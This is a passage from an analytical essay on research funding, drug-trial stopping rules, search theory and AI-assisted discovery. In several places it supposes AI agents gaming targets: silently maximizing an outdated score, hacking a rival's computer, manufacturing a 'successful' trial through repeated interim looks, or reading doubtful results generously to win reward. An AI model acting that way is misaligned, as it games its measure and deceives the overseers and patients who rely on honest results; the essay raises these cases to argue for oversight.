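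CASP continued, and its organizers dropped some of the easier categories and in 2022 added RNA structures and the binding of small molecules to proteins. That year, the deep-learning entries for RNA did worse than entries that used older methods with more human guidance. AlphaFold also predicts a protein's finished shape without explaining how the chain folds into it, and it is less useful for the many proteins that have no single stable shape. Bind Research, an FRO that has received initial support from a British government programme, will study how small molecules interact with these "disordered" proteins, to make them easier for drug developers to work on.

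AlphaFold is a strong counterexample to the claim that important AI discoveries require an agent with an open-ended aim. Its developers optimized it hard against known structures during training, but the finished program stops after each prediction. People replaced the test when it became too easy.

CASP had unusual advantages, however. Experimenters had spent decades building a public database of well over 100,000 protein structures that models could learn from. The score was also hard to raise without producing something of value, because biologists can use an accurate structure whatever method produced it. The Netflix Prize also had a hidden test set and an exact score, so those features alone don't explain CASP's success. CASP differed in that its organizers measured something scientists wanted in itself.

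### Choosing a target, and doing without one

A funder that picks the wrong target can waste its own money and years of other people's work. Convergent tries to reduce this risk by asking researchers what holds their fields back. Marblestone and Gamick think there may be 100 to 200 missing capabilities that suit an FRO. NSF selects broad topics and lets teams propose the outcomes. Prize sponsors usually choose the target alone, as Netflix did, but they need to know less than other funders about how to reach it.

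One of the best arguments for prizes is that a sponsor can fix the result and leave the method open, which can make room for an idea that experts would have passed over. Parliament did not have to guess whether a clock or observations of the moon would solve the longitude problem, while a grant committee of astronomers in 1714 might well have ignored clocks. With AI systems, the rules would also have to limit conduct, because "any method" could include breaking into a rival's computer.

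Defenders of fixed targets can also say that bad ones can be changed. DARPA moved its race from the desert to a city, and CASP changed its categories. Convergent's teams revise their goals even more often. But each correction depended on someone who understood the larger aim and had the authority to change the test. An AI system that only maximizes its score on the current target has no reason to point out that the target is no longer useful.

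Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, has doubts about optimizing for one target. He told Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, that optimization assumes people know exactly what they want to build and can make an institution fragile when the future is hard to predict. He prefers to try a variety of funding methods and to fund teams rather than projects. His programme still requires each team to show progress before it gets more money, so the variety comes from funding many bounded efforts.

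Some research doesn't suit either form. Marblestone and Gamick themselves say that most science doesn't need an FRO. The Institute for Progress' *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, published before NSF adopted the name, proposed separate awards for basic-science institutions and for nonprofits that build tools. NSF's robotics call also excludes theoretical ideas that are at too early a stage. Supporters reply that FROs help exploratory research indirectly, since a cheaper instrument lets scientists ask questions that nobody could have listed when the project began. This is a good defence, but it depends on other scientists being free to ask those questions.

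A foundation could already offer a prize for an Alzheimer's drug that slows patients' memory loss by a stated amount in a trial of a stated size. A prize for explaining what causes the disease would be much harder to define, because the judges would have to recognize a correct explanation, and researchers still disagree about what one would look like.

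## Drug development: stages, stopping rules and portfolios

Awarding a prize for an Alzheimer's drug would require a large clinical trial, and drug companies already run such trials without a prize. The companies' wider aims, such as better treatments and higher profits, have no upper limit. But each trial has a written plan, a budget and an end, after which the company decides whether to pay for the next one. Statisticians and economists have worked out rules for these decisions, and some of them can be used to calculate when a maximizer would give up.

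### From a target to an approved drug

Development usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body (often a protein) that researchers think contributes to a disease. Chemists look for compounds that act on the target, test them in cells and animals, and nominate the best one as a candidate for human trials. In phase 1, doctors give the candidate to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to see whether it is safe and how the body handles it. Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether it works against the disease. Phase 3 repeats the test in more patients, often against an existing treatment, before a regulator reviews the evidence.

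Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, tracked about 41,000 industry programmes between 2000 and 2015, counting each drug-disease pair as one programme. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives figures for 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | Main question | Passed, 2000–2015 | Passed, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is the drug safe enough to continue? | 66.4% | 47% |
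| Phase 2 | Does it work against this disease? | 58.3% | 28% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work in larger groups and against alternatives? | 59.0%, including review | 55% |
| Regulatory review | Do the benefits justify the risks? | Counted with phase 3 | 92% |
| Phase 1 to approval | | 13.8% | 6.7% |

The apparent halving of the success rate between the two periods is partly due to a difference in method. When a drug has records for phases 1 and 3 but none for phase 2, Wong and colleagues assume that it passed phase 2. This is often right, but companies sometimes skip phase 2, as Biogen did with its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The older method, which counts only recorded trials, gives an overall rate of 6.9% on the same data. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives a better indication of the recent trend, reporting a fall from 7.9% to 6.7% over three years.

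Multiplying the success rates of the three phases for 2000–2015 gives about 23% rather than the overall rate of 13.8%. The figures differ because a drug still in phase 2 counts as a phase 1 success but isn't counted in the overall rate until its outcome is known.

The chance of approval also varies widely by disease. Wong and colleagues found that it was 3.4% for cancer drugs, 15.0% for drugs acting on the brain and nervous system, and 33.4% for vaccines against infections. The cancer figure is low partly because companies try one drug against many cancers, and it rises to 11.4% when only each drug's leading use is counted. Programmes whose trials selected patients by a biomarker, such as a tumour mutation, were about twice as likely to win approval as those that did not (10.3% against 5.5%).

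Estimates of the cost per drug differ even more. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites an average of $704 million and a range of $318 million to $2.8 billion. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years and $670.8 million for the three phases of trials. The dollar figure includes the cost of failed programmes and of tying up money.

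### What a go/no-go decision buys

Late trials cost several times as much as early ones, so dropping weak drugs early saves money. Suppose a company has 100 candidates ready for phase 2, of which 20 work. Phase 2 costs $60 million per candidate and phase 3 costs $250 million. If the company skipped phase 2 and tested all 100 in phase 3, and the phase 3 results were always correct, it would spend $25 billion to find the 20 that work, or $1.25 billion each.

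Now suppose the company runs phase 2 first, and 80% of the working drugs pass along with 20% of the useless ones. That leaves 16 of each for phase 3. The company spends $6 billion on phase 2 and $8 billion on phase 3, and finds 16 drugs at $875 million each. This saves money because, as *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* describes, earlier decisions change the mix of drugs entering later trials. Here the share of drugs that work rises from a fifth at the start of phase 2 to half at the start of phase 3.

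The company has also dropped four good drugs. ARPA-E would have made the same kind of mistake if it had ended every project after two bad quarters. But the company could spend the $11 billion it saved on other candidates. With the full $25 billion, it could put about 179 candidates through both phases and find 28 or 29 drugs, as long as the extra candidates were as good as the first 100. In this example, that is more than it would have found without stopping early.

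To improve these decisions, AstraZeneca began in 2011 to base them on the "5Rs", five things that a project has to get right: the target, the tissue, the safety, the patient and the commercial potential. "Right tissue", for example, means that enough of the drug reaches the part of the body where it has to act. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) identifies these five factors in a review of the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010.

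According to The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018), the share of the unit's compounds that made it through phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. However, the figures come from the company's own report, and no similar unit kept the old rules for comparison. *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* also reports that productivity in the earlier period was below the industry average. Companies often improve somewhat after a bad period, so part of the rise may have happened without the reform.

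The later period is also too short to follow many drugs from start to finish. Most drugs in late trials between 2012 and 2016 would have entered development before the reform, so the 19% must depend partly on choices made before it.

BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that unfamiliar biology would be a better test. This matters for discovery because a company can raise its success rate by avoiding difficult diseases. A company that starts 100 hard projects and succeeds in 5 has a lower success rate than one that starts 10 easy projects and succeeds in 2 (5% against 20%), but it produces more drugs.

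### Looking at the data before the end

Researchers may also want to stop a trial early. If a drug is clearly harmful or useless, continuing exposes patients to risk for no benefit, and if it clearly works, the patients on placebo are missing an effective treatment. But each extra look at the data increases the chance of mistaking luck for a real effect.

Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk that a useless drug will appear to work. If they test at this level after each fifth of the patients and stop at the first positive result, the total risk rises to about 14%. Five tests on unrelated data would give a risk of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The risk here is lower because each test includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

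Group sequential designs correct the problem by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Let Zₖ be the difference between the treated and untreated patients at look k, divided by its standard error. Statisticians choose thresholds c₁ to c₅ so that

P(|Zₖ| ≥ cₖ at one or more looks, if the drug does nothing) = 0.05.

A trial with a single test uses a threshold of 1.96. Stuart Pocock's 1977 design, with five looks, uses 2.41 each time. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls, which for five looks is 2.04 × √(5/k). The table gives the p-value that a result has to beat in each design. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug does nothing.)

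| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Total false-positive risk | About 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end needs roughly a fifth more patients than one with a single test. With O'Brien and Fleming's design, a trial that runs to the end needs only about 3% more, and its last test is almost as easy to pass as the test in a single-test trial. If the drug works well, a trial using either design will usually finish early and need fewer patients on average.

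Trials can also stop for futility, when success has become unlikely, but applying a stopping rule doesn't settle what an ambiguous result means. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two phase 3 trials of aducanumab for futility. Seven months later, after analyzing more of the patients' data, the company announced that one trial had succeeded and the other had failed. US regulators approved the drug in 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that clumps in patients' brains, although many experts doubted that it slowed memory loss. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

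The number of interim looks at the data also needs a limit. In theory, a researcher who tests at the 5% level after every patient and can continue indefinitely will eventually get a positive result for a useless drug. An agent told to cure a disease could produce a "successful" trial this way without faking any data. Trial teams therefore set the schedule of looks, or at least the rule for spacing them, in advance, and an independent committee usually examines the interim results so that the sponsor doesn't see them.

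### When another study is worth its cost

Before starting a trial, a company can ask how much it should pay to reduce its uncertainty. Suppose a trial costs 100 and returns 400 if the drug works, and the drug has a 0.2 probability of working. The trial's expected value is 0.2 × 400 − 100 = −20, so the company should skip it and get 0.

Now suppose a pilot study could reveal with certainty whether the drug works. In 80% of cases the company would learn that it doesn't and stop there. In the other 20% it would run the trial and gain 300. The average is 60, so the pilot is worth up to 60, even though the trial alone was a bad investment. Decision theorists call this the value of information:

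value of information = average value of the best choice after the result − value of the best choice without it.

Real pilots sometimes give wrong results. If this one gives a good result for 80% of working drugs and 20% of useless ones, the company will see a good result 32% of the time, and half of the drugs with good results will work. The pilot is then worth 0.32 × (0.5 × 400 − 100) = 32. If it gave good results for 60% of useless drugs, it would be worth nothing, because the company would only break even by acting on a good result.

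A decision-maker that counts costs will stop checking, no matter how uncertain it still is, once another check would cost more than it is worth.

But a larger prize can make such a decision-maker harder to stop. Suppose the drug would return 4,000 instead of 400, and the imperfect pilot gives a bad result. The drug still has about a 6% chance of working, so the trial would return 235 on average and cost 100. With a return of 400, the company would have stopped after this result. Under the same rule, it should now run the trial whatever the pilot's result, so the pilot is worthless as a go/no-go test.

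### Weitzman's rule for ordering long shots

Companies rarely consider one project alone. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) works out the best order in which to try several projects when only the best result will be used. In his model, each project is a closed box. Opening a box costs something and reveals a reward, and the searcher can stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far.

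Suppose a project costs c, succeeds with probability p and pays R if it succeeds. Imagine that the searcher already holds a result worth z. Trying the project would leave it with an average of

−c + pR + (1 − p)z,

because it keeps z if the project fails. Setting this equal to z gives the point at which trying and stopping are equally good:

pz = pR − c, so z = R − c/p.

This z is the project's reservation value. A searcher who already holds something worth more than z should not pursue the project. The term c/p is the average cost of getting one success if there were endless copies of the project, since the searcher would need 1/p attempts on average.

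Weitzman proved that the best strategy is to try projects in order of reservation value, starting with the highest. The search ends when the best result so far is worth more than the reservation value of every remaining project.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Reward | 1,000 | 400 |
| Cost | 50 | 50 |
| Expected net value alone | 50 | 150 |
| Reservation value | 1,000 − 500 = 500 | 400 − 100 = 300 |

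A should go first, even though B looks like the better project. If A succeeds, the searcher has 1,000 and stops. If A fails, the searcher tries B, which is worth 150. The expected total is −50 + 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 150 = 185.

If B goes first and succeeds, the searcher holds 400, which is below A's reservation value of 500. Trying A is then worth −50 + 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 400 = 410, slightly more than stopping. If B fails, trying A is worth 50. Trying B first is therefore worth −50 + 0.5 × 410 + 0.5 × 50 = 180.

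The difference of 5 arises because a searcher that starts with A has a 10% chance of not having to pay 50 for B, while one that starts with B always goes on to A. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation for a similar example.

In Weitzman's own example, a research department has two possible ways to make the same product. One is cheaper and quicker to develop and has a much higher expected value, but the department should still try the long shot first, because that order has an expected value of 56.3 and the reverse order 55.9. Getting the order wrong loses little in either example, but never trying the long shot loses more. In the example with A and B, trying only B gives 150 instead of 185. Weitzman's rule, unlike a quantilizer, puts some rare good ideas at the top of the list.

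### Why a bigger prize means a longer search

A searcher that follows Weitzman's rule is a maximizer, but it still stops searching. How good a result it needs before stopping depends on how much success is worth. If project A's reward is 1,000, the searcher stops before trying A if it already has something worth more than 500, or half the reward. If the reward were 10,000, with the same cost and the same chance of success, the reservation value would be 10,000 − 500 = 9,500, or 95% of the reward.

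It would also try less promising projects. A project is worth starting from scratch only if pR is greater than c. At a cost of 50, the chance of success must be above 5% when the reward is 1,000, and above 0.5% when it is 10,000. If a laboratory's possible treatments have chances of success of 40%, 20%, 10% and so on, and none works, it gives up after three treatments with the smaller reward and after seven with the larger one. If there were enough treatments and each had a 10% chance, it would keep going until one succeeded with either reward.

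A maximizer that accounts for its costs therefore does stop, but it stops later when its aim is more valuable, and it may stop very late when the aim is a cure.

Among other limitations, Weitzman notes that the searcher in his model can't learn about one project from another, abandon a project halfway, run several at once or come across new opportunities. Scientists do all four, and a laboratory that keeps inventing new candidates with high reservation values might never reach the end of its list.

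The model also assumes that only the best result counts. This is reasonable when the results are two ways of making the same product, but a second Alzheimer's drug might help patients who don't respond to the first. If the aim is to reduce suffering as much as possible, there is still reason to look for another treatment after one succeeds.

### Spreading the risk

Even a good project will probably fail, which is a serious problem for a company that has only one. At the latest industry-wide success rate of 6.7%, a drug entering phase 1 has a 93% chance of never reaching patients. With ten independent drugs, the chance that none succeeds is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, and with fifty it is about 3%. The expected number of approvals per drug stays the same, but the share that succeeds becomes more predictable. For n independent drugs that each have a chance p of success, the standard deviation of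 that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.067, that is 25 percentage points for one drug and 3.5 for fifty.

However, the drugs have to fail for different reasons. Suppose all fifty depend on one theory of the disease, which has a 13.4% chance of being right. If the theory is right, each drug has a 50% chance of approval, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each drug still has a 6.7% chance of approval, but the chance that none succeeds is now about 87% instead of 3%. Alzheimer's research came close to this, because many companies worked for years on drugs against amyloid. Most of the drugs failed, though two, lecanemab and donanemab, have since won approval after modestly slowing patients' decline.

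A portfolio may also make it easier to stop developing a drug, because managers with fifty drugs can move the money to another one. Managers whose company depends on a single drug have a strong reason to interpret a doubtful phase 2 result generously. An AI system responsible for one drug and rewarded only if that drug succeeds would have the same incentive. Someone who oversees the whole portfolio is better placed to decide whether to continue.

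### AI-designed drugs in trials

The best-known test of AI in this process is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease scars the lungs, and patients typically survive three or four years after diagnosis. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), one of the company's AI programs prioritized the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and another generated and refined the molecule.

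*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports about 18 months from finding the target to nominating a candidate, including tests in animals. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives three to five years as typical for this stage. The TNIK inhibitor then went through ordinary safety trials, one with 78 healthy volunteers.

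Results from the phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients, were published in 2025. The trial ran for 12 weeks with 71 patients at 22 centres in China, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the hospital that led it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how researchers randomly assigned the patients in equal numbers to one of three doses or a placebo, on top of their usual treatment. The drug was safe enough to continue testing, though some patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

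The researchers measured lung function by forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that patients on the highest once-daily dose, 60 mg, gained an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval, 10.9 to 185.9). Those on placebo lost an average of 20.3 ml (95% confidence interval, a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6). The quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive, although patients on 60 mg once daily reported less trouble with coughing.

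A gain is encouraging in a disease that normally only gets worse, but each group had only about 18 patients. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the difference between the groups at 119 ml, with a 95% interval from about −10 to 250, so the trial doesn't rule out that the drug has no effect. The 60 mg group was also one of three that received the drug, and picking the best of several groups favours lucky results, as repeated looks at the data do. The trial mainly tested safety, and the researchers called for longer and larger trials.

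One of those trials began in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, treat them for 52 weeks, and measure mainly how fast their forced vital capacity declines. The trial's lead investigator expects final approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well. That is at least twice as long as the AI-assisted search for the target and the molecule took.

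The wider evidence also points to improvement mainly in the early stages. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small biotechnology companies passed phase 1, a substantially higher share than among comparable programmes without AI. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few programmes had finished phase 3 to compare. Most of the AI-enabled programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target.

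*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* cites an earlier analysis that found a similar pattern, with 80–90% passing phase 1 and about 40% passing phase 2. It explains that phase 1 mostly tests the properties of the molecule, which AI programs seem good at improving. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and even a well-designed molecule won't help them if the target is wrong.

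Even the phase 1 advantage is open to dispute. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The samples are also small. Roland used a limited set of programmes with verified AI involvement, and the earlier analysis covered around sixty to seventy-five molecules.

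The advantage, if real, would still be valuable. Raising the phase 1 pass rate from 47% to 75%, with the later rates unchanged, would lift a drug's overall chance of approval from 6.7% to about 10.6%. Raising the phase 2 rate from 28% to 45% would raise it by about as much, and would probably require better knowledge of what causes the disease.

AI has not yet shortened clinical development across the industry. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* found that overall development times grew in 2025, as trials took longer and the gaps between them increased by three months. Better software might help companies find patients and close those gaps, but a 52-week trial must still follow each patient for 52 weeks. Insilico says it nominated nine new candidates in roughly the first nine months of 2026. If other companies also speed up discovery, more drugs will compete for the same patients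 and trial centres, and companies will have to choose more carefully which ones to test.

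## Curiosity-driven research and unplanned discovery

A drug trial tests a chosen compound against a specific disease, but the biology behind that choice often comes from scientists who had no drug in mind. This is the basis of an old objection to organizing research around set goals. If nobody can predict which discoveries will matter, a funder that pays only for results specified in advance will miss many of the best ones.

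### Useless knowledge and Pasteur's quadrant

Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, argued for curiosity-driven research in his 1939 essay "The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge". He recalled asking George Eastman, the camera manufacturer, who was the most useful scientific worker in the world. Eastman named Guglielmo Marconi, for the radio. Flexner answered that Marconi's contribution was practically negligible, because James Clerk Maxwell had already worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves and Heinrich Hertz had detected them, both without caring whether the waves were useful.

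Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War, turned the idea into policy. His 1945 report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, argued that practical progress depends on basic research, which scientists do without thinking of practical ends. He wanted the government to give scientists stable funding for years at a time and let them choose their own subjects. He proposed a budget of $33.5 million in the first year, rising to $122.5 million by the fifth.

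The political scientist Donald Stokes objected in 1997 that Bush had put understanding and usefulness at opposite ends of one line. Stokes treated them as separate goals. Niels Bohr wanted to understand the atom without a use in view, while Thomas Edison wanted working products and had little interest in theory. Louis Pasteur wanted both. In the 1850s a manufacturer in Lille asked him why batches of beetroot alcohol kept spoiling, and Pasteur's work on the problem helped establish that microbes cause fermentation.

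Research with a practical aim can therefore produce basic discoveries, and Stokes called this kind of work "Pasteur's quadrant". The National Academies place most of ARPA-E's projects there, by design. But Stokes's scheme sorts research only by what motivates it, so it doesn't show how much freedom researchers need once they are funded.

### Why exploring needs time and forgiveness

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models that problem as a choice between a known method, which succeeds with probability p₁, and a new method, whose chance of success is uncertain. The new method's estimated chance starts below p₁, but a success would raise it above p₁.

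For example, suppose an established laboratory technique works 60% of the time. A new one is equally likely to be good, working 90% of the time, or bad, working 10% of the time. The first attempt with the new technique has a 50% chance of success. After a success, the new technique is probably good, and the chance of succeeding again rises to 82%. After a failure, the chance falls to 18%, and the researcher should go back to the established technique.

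With only one round to play, trying the new technique is a mistake, because 0.5 expected successes is less than 0.6. Over two rounds it is very slightly better, with 1.21 expected successes against 1.20. Over ten rounds, a researcher who tries it once and then sticks with whichever technique looks better can expect 6.89 successes against 6. What the first attempt teaches is worth more when there is more time to use it. For two rounds, Manso's general condition is that exploring pays when

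E[p₂] ≥ p₁ − p₁(s − p₁)/(1 + s − p₁),

where E[p₂] is the new method's chance of success at the start and s is its chance after one success. The fraction is the amount of early success worth giving up in order to learn. Here it is about 0.11, so the new technique is worth trying if its initial chance is at least 0.49.

Paying somebody else to explore is harder. Manso assumes that the funder sees successes and failures but not which method the researcher used, and that the researcher can also choose not to work. In the same example, the two methods would produce these results.

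| Result | Established technique throughout | New technique first |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in round one | 40% | 50% |
| Success in both rounds | 36% | 41% |
| Success, then failure | 24% | 9% |

A bonus for succeeding in round one would push the researcher towards the established technique, which succeeds more often at first. Manso's best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for an early success and saves the reward for later. It can even pay for an early failure. In the example, the new technique makes failure in round one 1.25 times as likely and two successes only 1.14 times as likely, so an early failure is better evidence that the researcher tried something new. A researcher who fails twice could then earn more than one who succeeds and then fails. Because paying for failure also tempts people to do nothing, the contract must include a large enough reward for succeeding twice.

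In the model, the threat of ending a project after an early failure discourages shirking, but it also encourages the researcher to stick to the established method. Which effect matters more depends on whether the researcher is more tempted to shirk or to use that method. A go/no-go decision after a few months may therefore ruin some programmes without harming others.

Manso describes a case at Bank of America, which set aside 25 branches for testing new services and told the team to expect 30% of its experiments to fail. Only 10% failed in the first year. The team's leader said the rest of the bank might not accept the team if it had too many failures. The bank's official tolerance of failure did not help much while the staff still expected failures to count against them.

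In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, Ederer and Manso tested the theory in the laboratory by having people run a simulated lemonade stand. Participants could adjust a familiar strategy or look for a better one. Those whose pay depended only on profits in the later rounds innovated more and performed better than those who received a fixed wage or a share of profits throughout. Running a lemonade stand is very different from doing cell biology, but the experiment isolates the effect of the pay scheme, which studies of real scientists can't do.

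The explorer in Manso's model still maximizes expected success over a fixed number of rounds. Exploration requires a longer horizon than routine work, but the argument doesn't require an unlimited one, and two rounds were enough in the example. The difficulty over pay also shrinks as the funder sees more of what the researcher is doing, so an AI agent that logs every experiment might be easier to reward for exploring than a person.

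### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), the best-known test on real scientists, compared two ways of funding biology in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, funds scientists rather than projects. Appointments last five years, and the first review is lenient. Investigators who are not renewed get about two more years of support to wind down. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds a specific project for three to five years. Renewal depends on results, and reviewers tend not to forgive failure.

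HHMI picks people who are already outstanding, so the researchers compared 73 HHMI investigators, appointed in the mid-1990s, with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They estimated from each scientist's record how likely an HHMI appointment had been, and gave more weight to the award winners who most resembled the appointees. Then they compared how much each group's output changed after the time of appointment.

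HHMI investigators published about 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before the appointment. The keywords on their papers also moved further from their earlier subjects.

The scientists had more hits and more flops, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. If HHMI had only picked better scientists, one might expect more hits and fewer flops. The increase in both is therefore more convincing evidence of risk-taking than a rise in citations alone, though scientists who publish more papers of every kind will also publish more bad ones.

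Selection could still explain part of the effect. The weighting can only account for what appears in a scientist's record, and HHMI's judges may have spotted good ideas that had not yet led to papers. Scientists with such ideas would have done well anyway. HHMI investigators also received more money, and the institute's name may attract better students and more citations. Even if HHMI's support caused the whole effect, the study can't separate the contributions of the longer term, the lenient review, the freedom to change subject and the extra money, because HHMI offers them all together. Giving the same terms to an average laboratory might also produce more flops without many more hits.

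Still, this is probably the strongest evidence that close control makes science worse. It supports funding scientists for five years rather than three, and funding people rather than projects, but HHMI's appointments also have budgets and reviews.

### Where NIH grants end up

Flexner chose his examples after the radio had succeeded. A fairer method is to start with a large number of grants and see what became of them. In 2017, Li, Azoulay and Sampat did this in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* for 365,380 grants, almost all that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007. They looked for patents that acknowledged a grant directly, and for private companies' patents that cited a paper the grant had paid for.

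| Link from grant to patent | Share of grants, any life-science patent | Share of grants, patent on a marketed drug |
|---|---|---|
| The patent acknowledges the grant | 8.4% | Less than 1% |
| A company's patent cites research from the grant | 31% | 5% |

Most of the measurable benefit therefore reached companies through published papers, which anyone could read. A funder that judged its grants by the patents the scientists themselves filed would miss most of the grants' practical influence.

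To compare basic and applied work, Li and colleagues used software to match each grant's summary to medical keywords, and counted a grant as disease-oriented if it matched at least one disease. Companies' patents cited research from 35% of the disease-oriented grants and 30% of the other grants. For patents on marketed drugs, the two groups did about equally well, though the other grants took longer to produce results and kept producing them for longer. Research on simple organisms did almost as well as research on more complex ones.

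Companies cite curiosity-driven biology nearly as often as applied research, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it wastes money. But Li and colleagues also found little evidence that basic research is much more valuable than applied research, a claim that Flexner's essay might suggest. Citations are a rough measure of value, because companies cite papers partly for legal reasons and a citation doesn't prove that the invention depended on the research. They also miss some influences, such as the training that a grant gives to students.

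The method can also trace research from one disease to another, for instance from a cancer grant to a patent on an AIDS treatment, although the main results don't report how often this happens. The AIDS drug AZT came out of cancer research. The chemist Jerome Horwitz first made the compound in 1964, with NIH money, while looking for cancer drugs, but it failed against leukaemia in mice. In the 1980s scientists found that it blocked HIV, and in 1987 it became the first approved AIDS drug. The original grant could not have included this use because HIV had not yet been discovered.

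A citation doesn't prove that the grant caused the patent, since companies might have made the same discoveries a little later. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues addressed this in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* by using quirks in NIH's review rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. They found that the additional funding led to more private patents.

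### Four kinds of serendipity

AZT, often called a lucky discovery, came from a search with a clear target. In a 2018 paper on serendipity, Ohid Yaqub distinguishes this kind of luck from three others by whether the researchers were looking for something in particular and what sort of problem the discovery solved. He named the four types after the writer Horace Walpole, who coined the word "serendipity", the sociologist Robert Merton, Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

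| Type | Search | What the discovery solved | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Targeted | A different problem | Pfizer tested sildenafil for angina, and trial volunteers reported erections. The company sold it as Viagra. |
| Mertonian | Targeted | The intended problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear wanted rubber that stayed firm in the heat. He is said to have found the method when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove. |
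| Bushian | Untargeted | An existing problem, straight away | Wilhelm Röntgen noticed X-rays in 1895 while studying electrical discharges. Doctors were using them within months to find broken bones and bullets. |
| Stephanian | Untargeted | A problem that arose later | Thomas Brock found a heat-loving bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring in the 1960s. In the 1980s its enzyme made it practical to copy DNA automatically. |

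Two of the four types begin with a target, so a target doesn't prevent surprises. Pfizer needed somebody who noticed the side effect, reported it and could get money for a new project. If a contract had paid Goodyear only for following a fixed list of recipes, he might not have made his discovery.

The Stephanian cases are the hardest to plan for. When Brock was collecting samples, nobody had yet invented the method that would need the enzyme, so no milestone could have measured his progress towards it. Bush's argument for free inquiry is strongest in these cases. But a funder can't use a collection of lucky discoveries, or a list of DARPA's successes, to work out how much untargeted research to fund.

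### Searching for novelty alone

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) suspected that pursuing a goal directly can stop a search from reaching it, because the steps on the way often don't look like progress. They tested this with simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. A program started with simple controllers for the robots, selected some of them, made altered copies and repeated the process.

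The usual approach would select the robots that finished closest to the goal. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search ignored the goal and selected robots that finished somewhere new. It scored a robot by its average distance from the k most similar results so far:

novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ distance(x, μᵢ),

where x is the place where the robot stopped and μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest places where other robots had stopped. A robot that reached an empty corner scored well, and a robot that crashed into the same wall as fifty others scored badly.

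The harder of the two mazes had a dead end close to the goal. Robots selected for closeness to the goal got stuck there, because leaving the dead end meant first moving further away. Each method had 40 runs, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

| Selection rule | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|
| Finish somewhere new | 39 of 40 |
| Finish close to the goal | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 4 of 40 |

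On the harder maze, pursuing the goal was no better than choosing at random. On the easier maze, novelty search and the goal-directed method both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed only about a third as many attempts. An optimizer with a bad measure of progress can do worse than a program that ignores the goal.

The result depends heavily on the maze being enclosed. A closed maze has a limited number of places to stop, so a program that keeps looking for new ones will eventually reach the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could be rewarded for wandering off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and the goal-directed method in 2.

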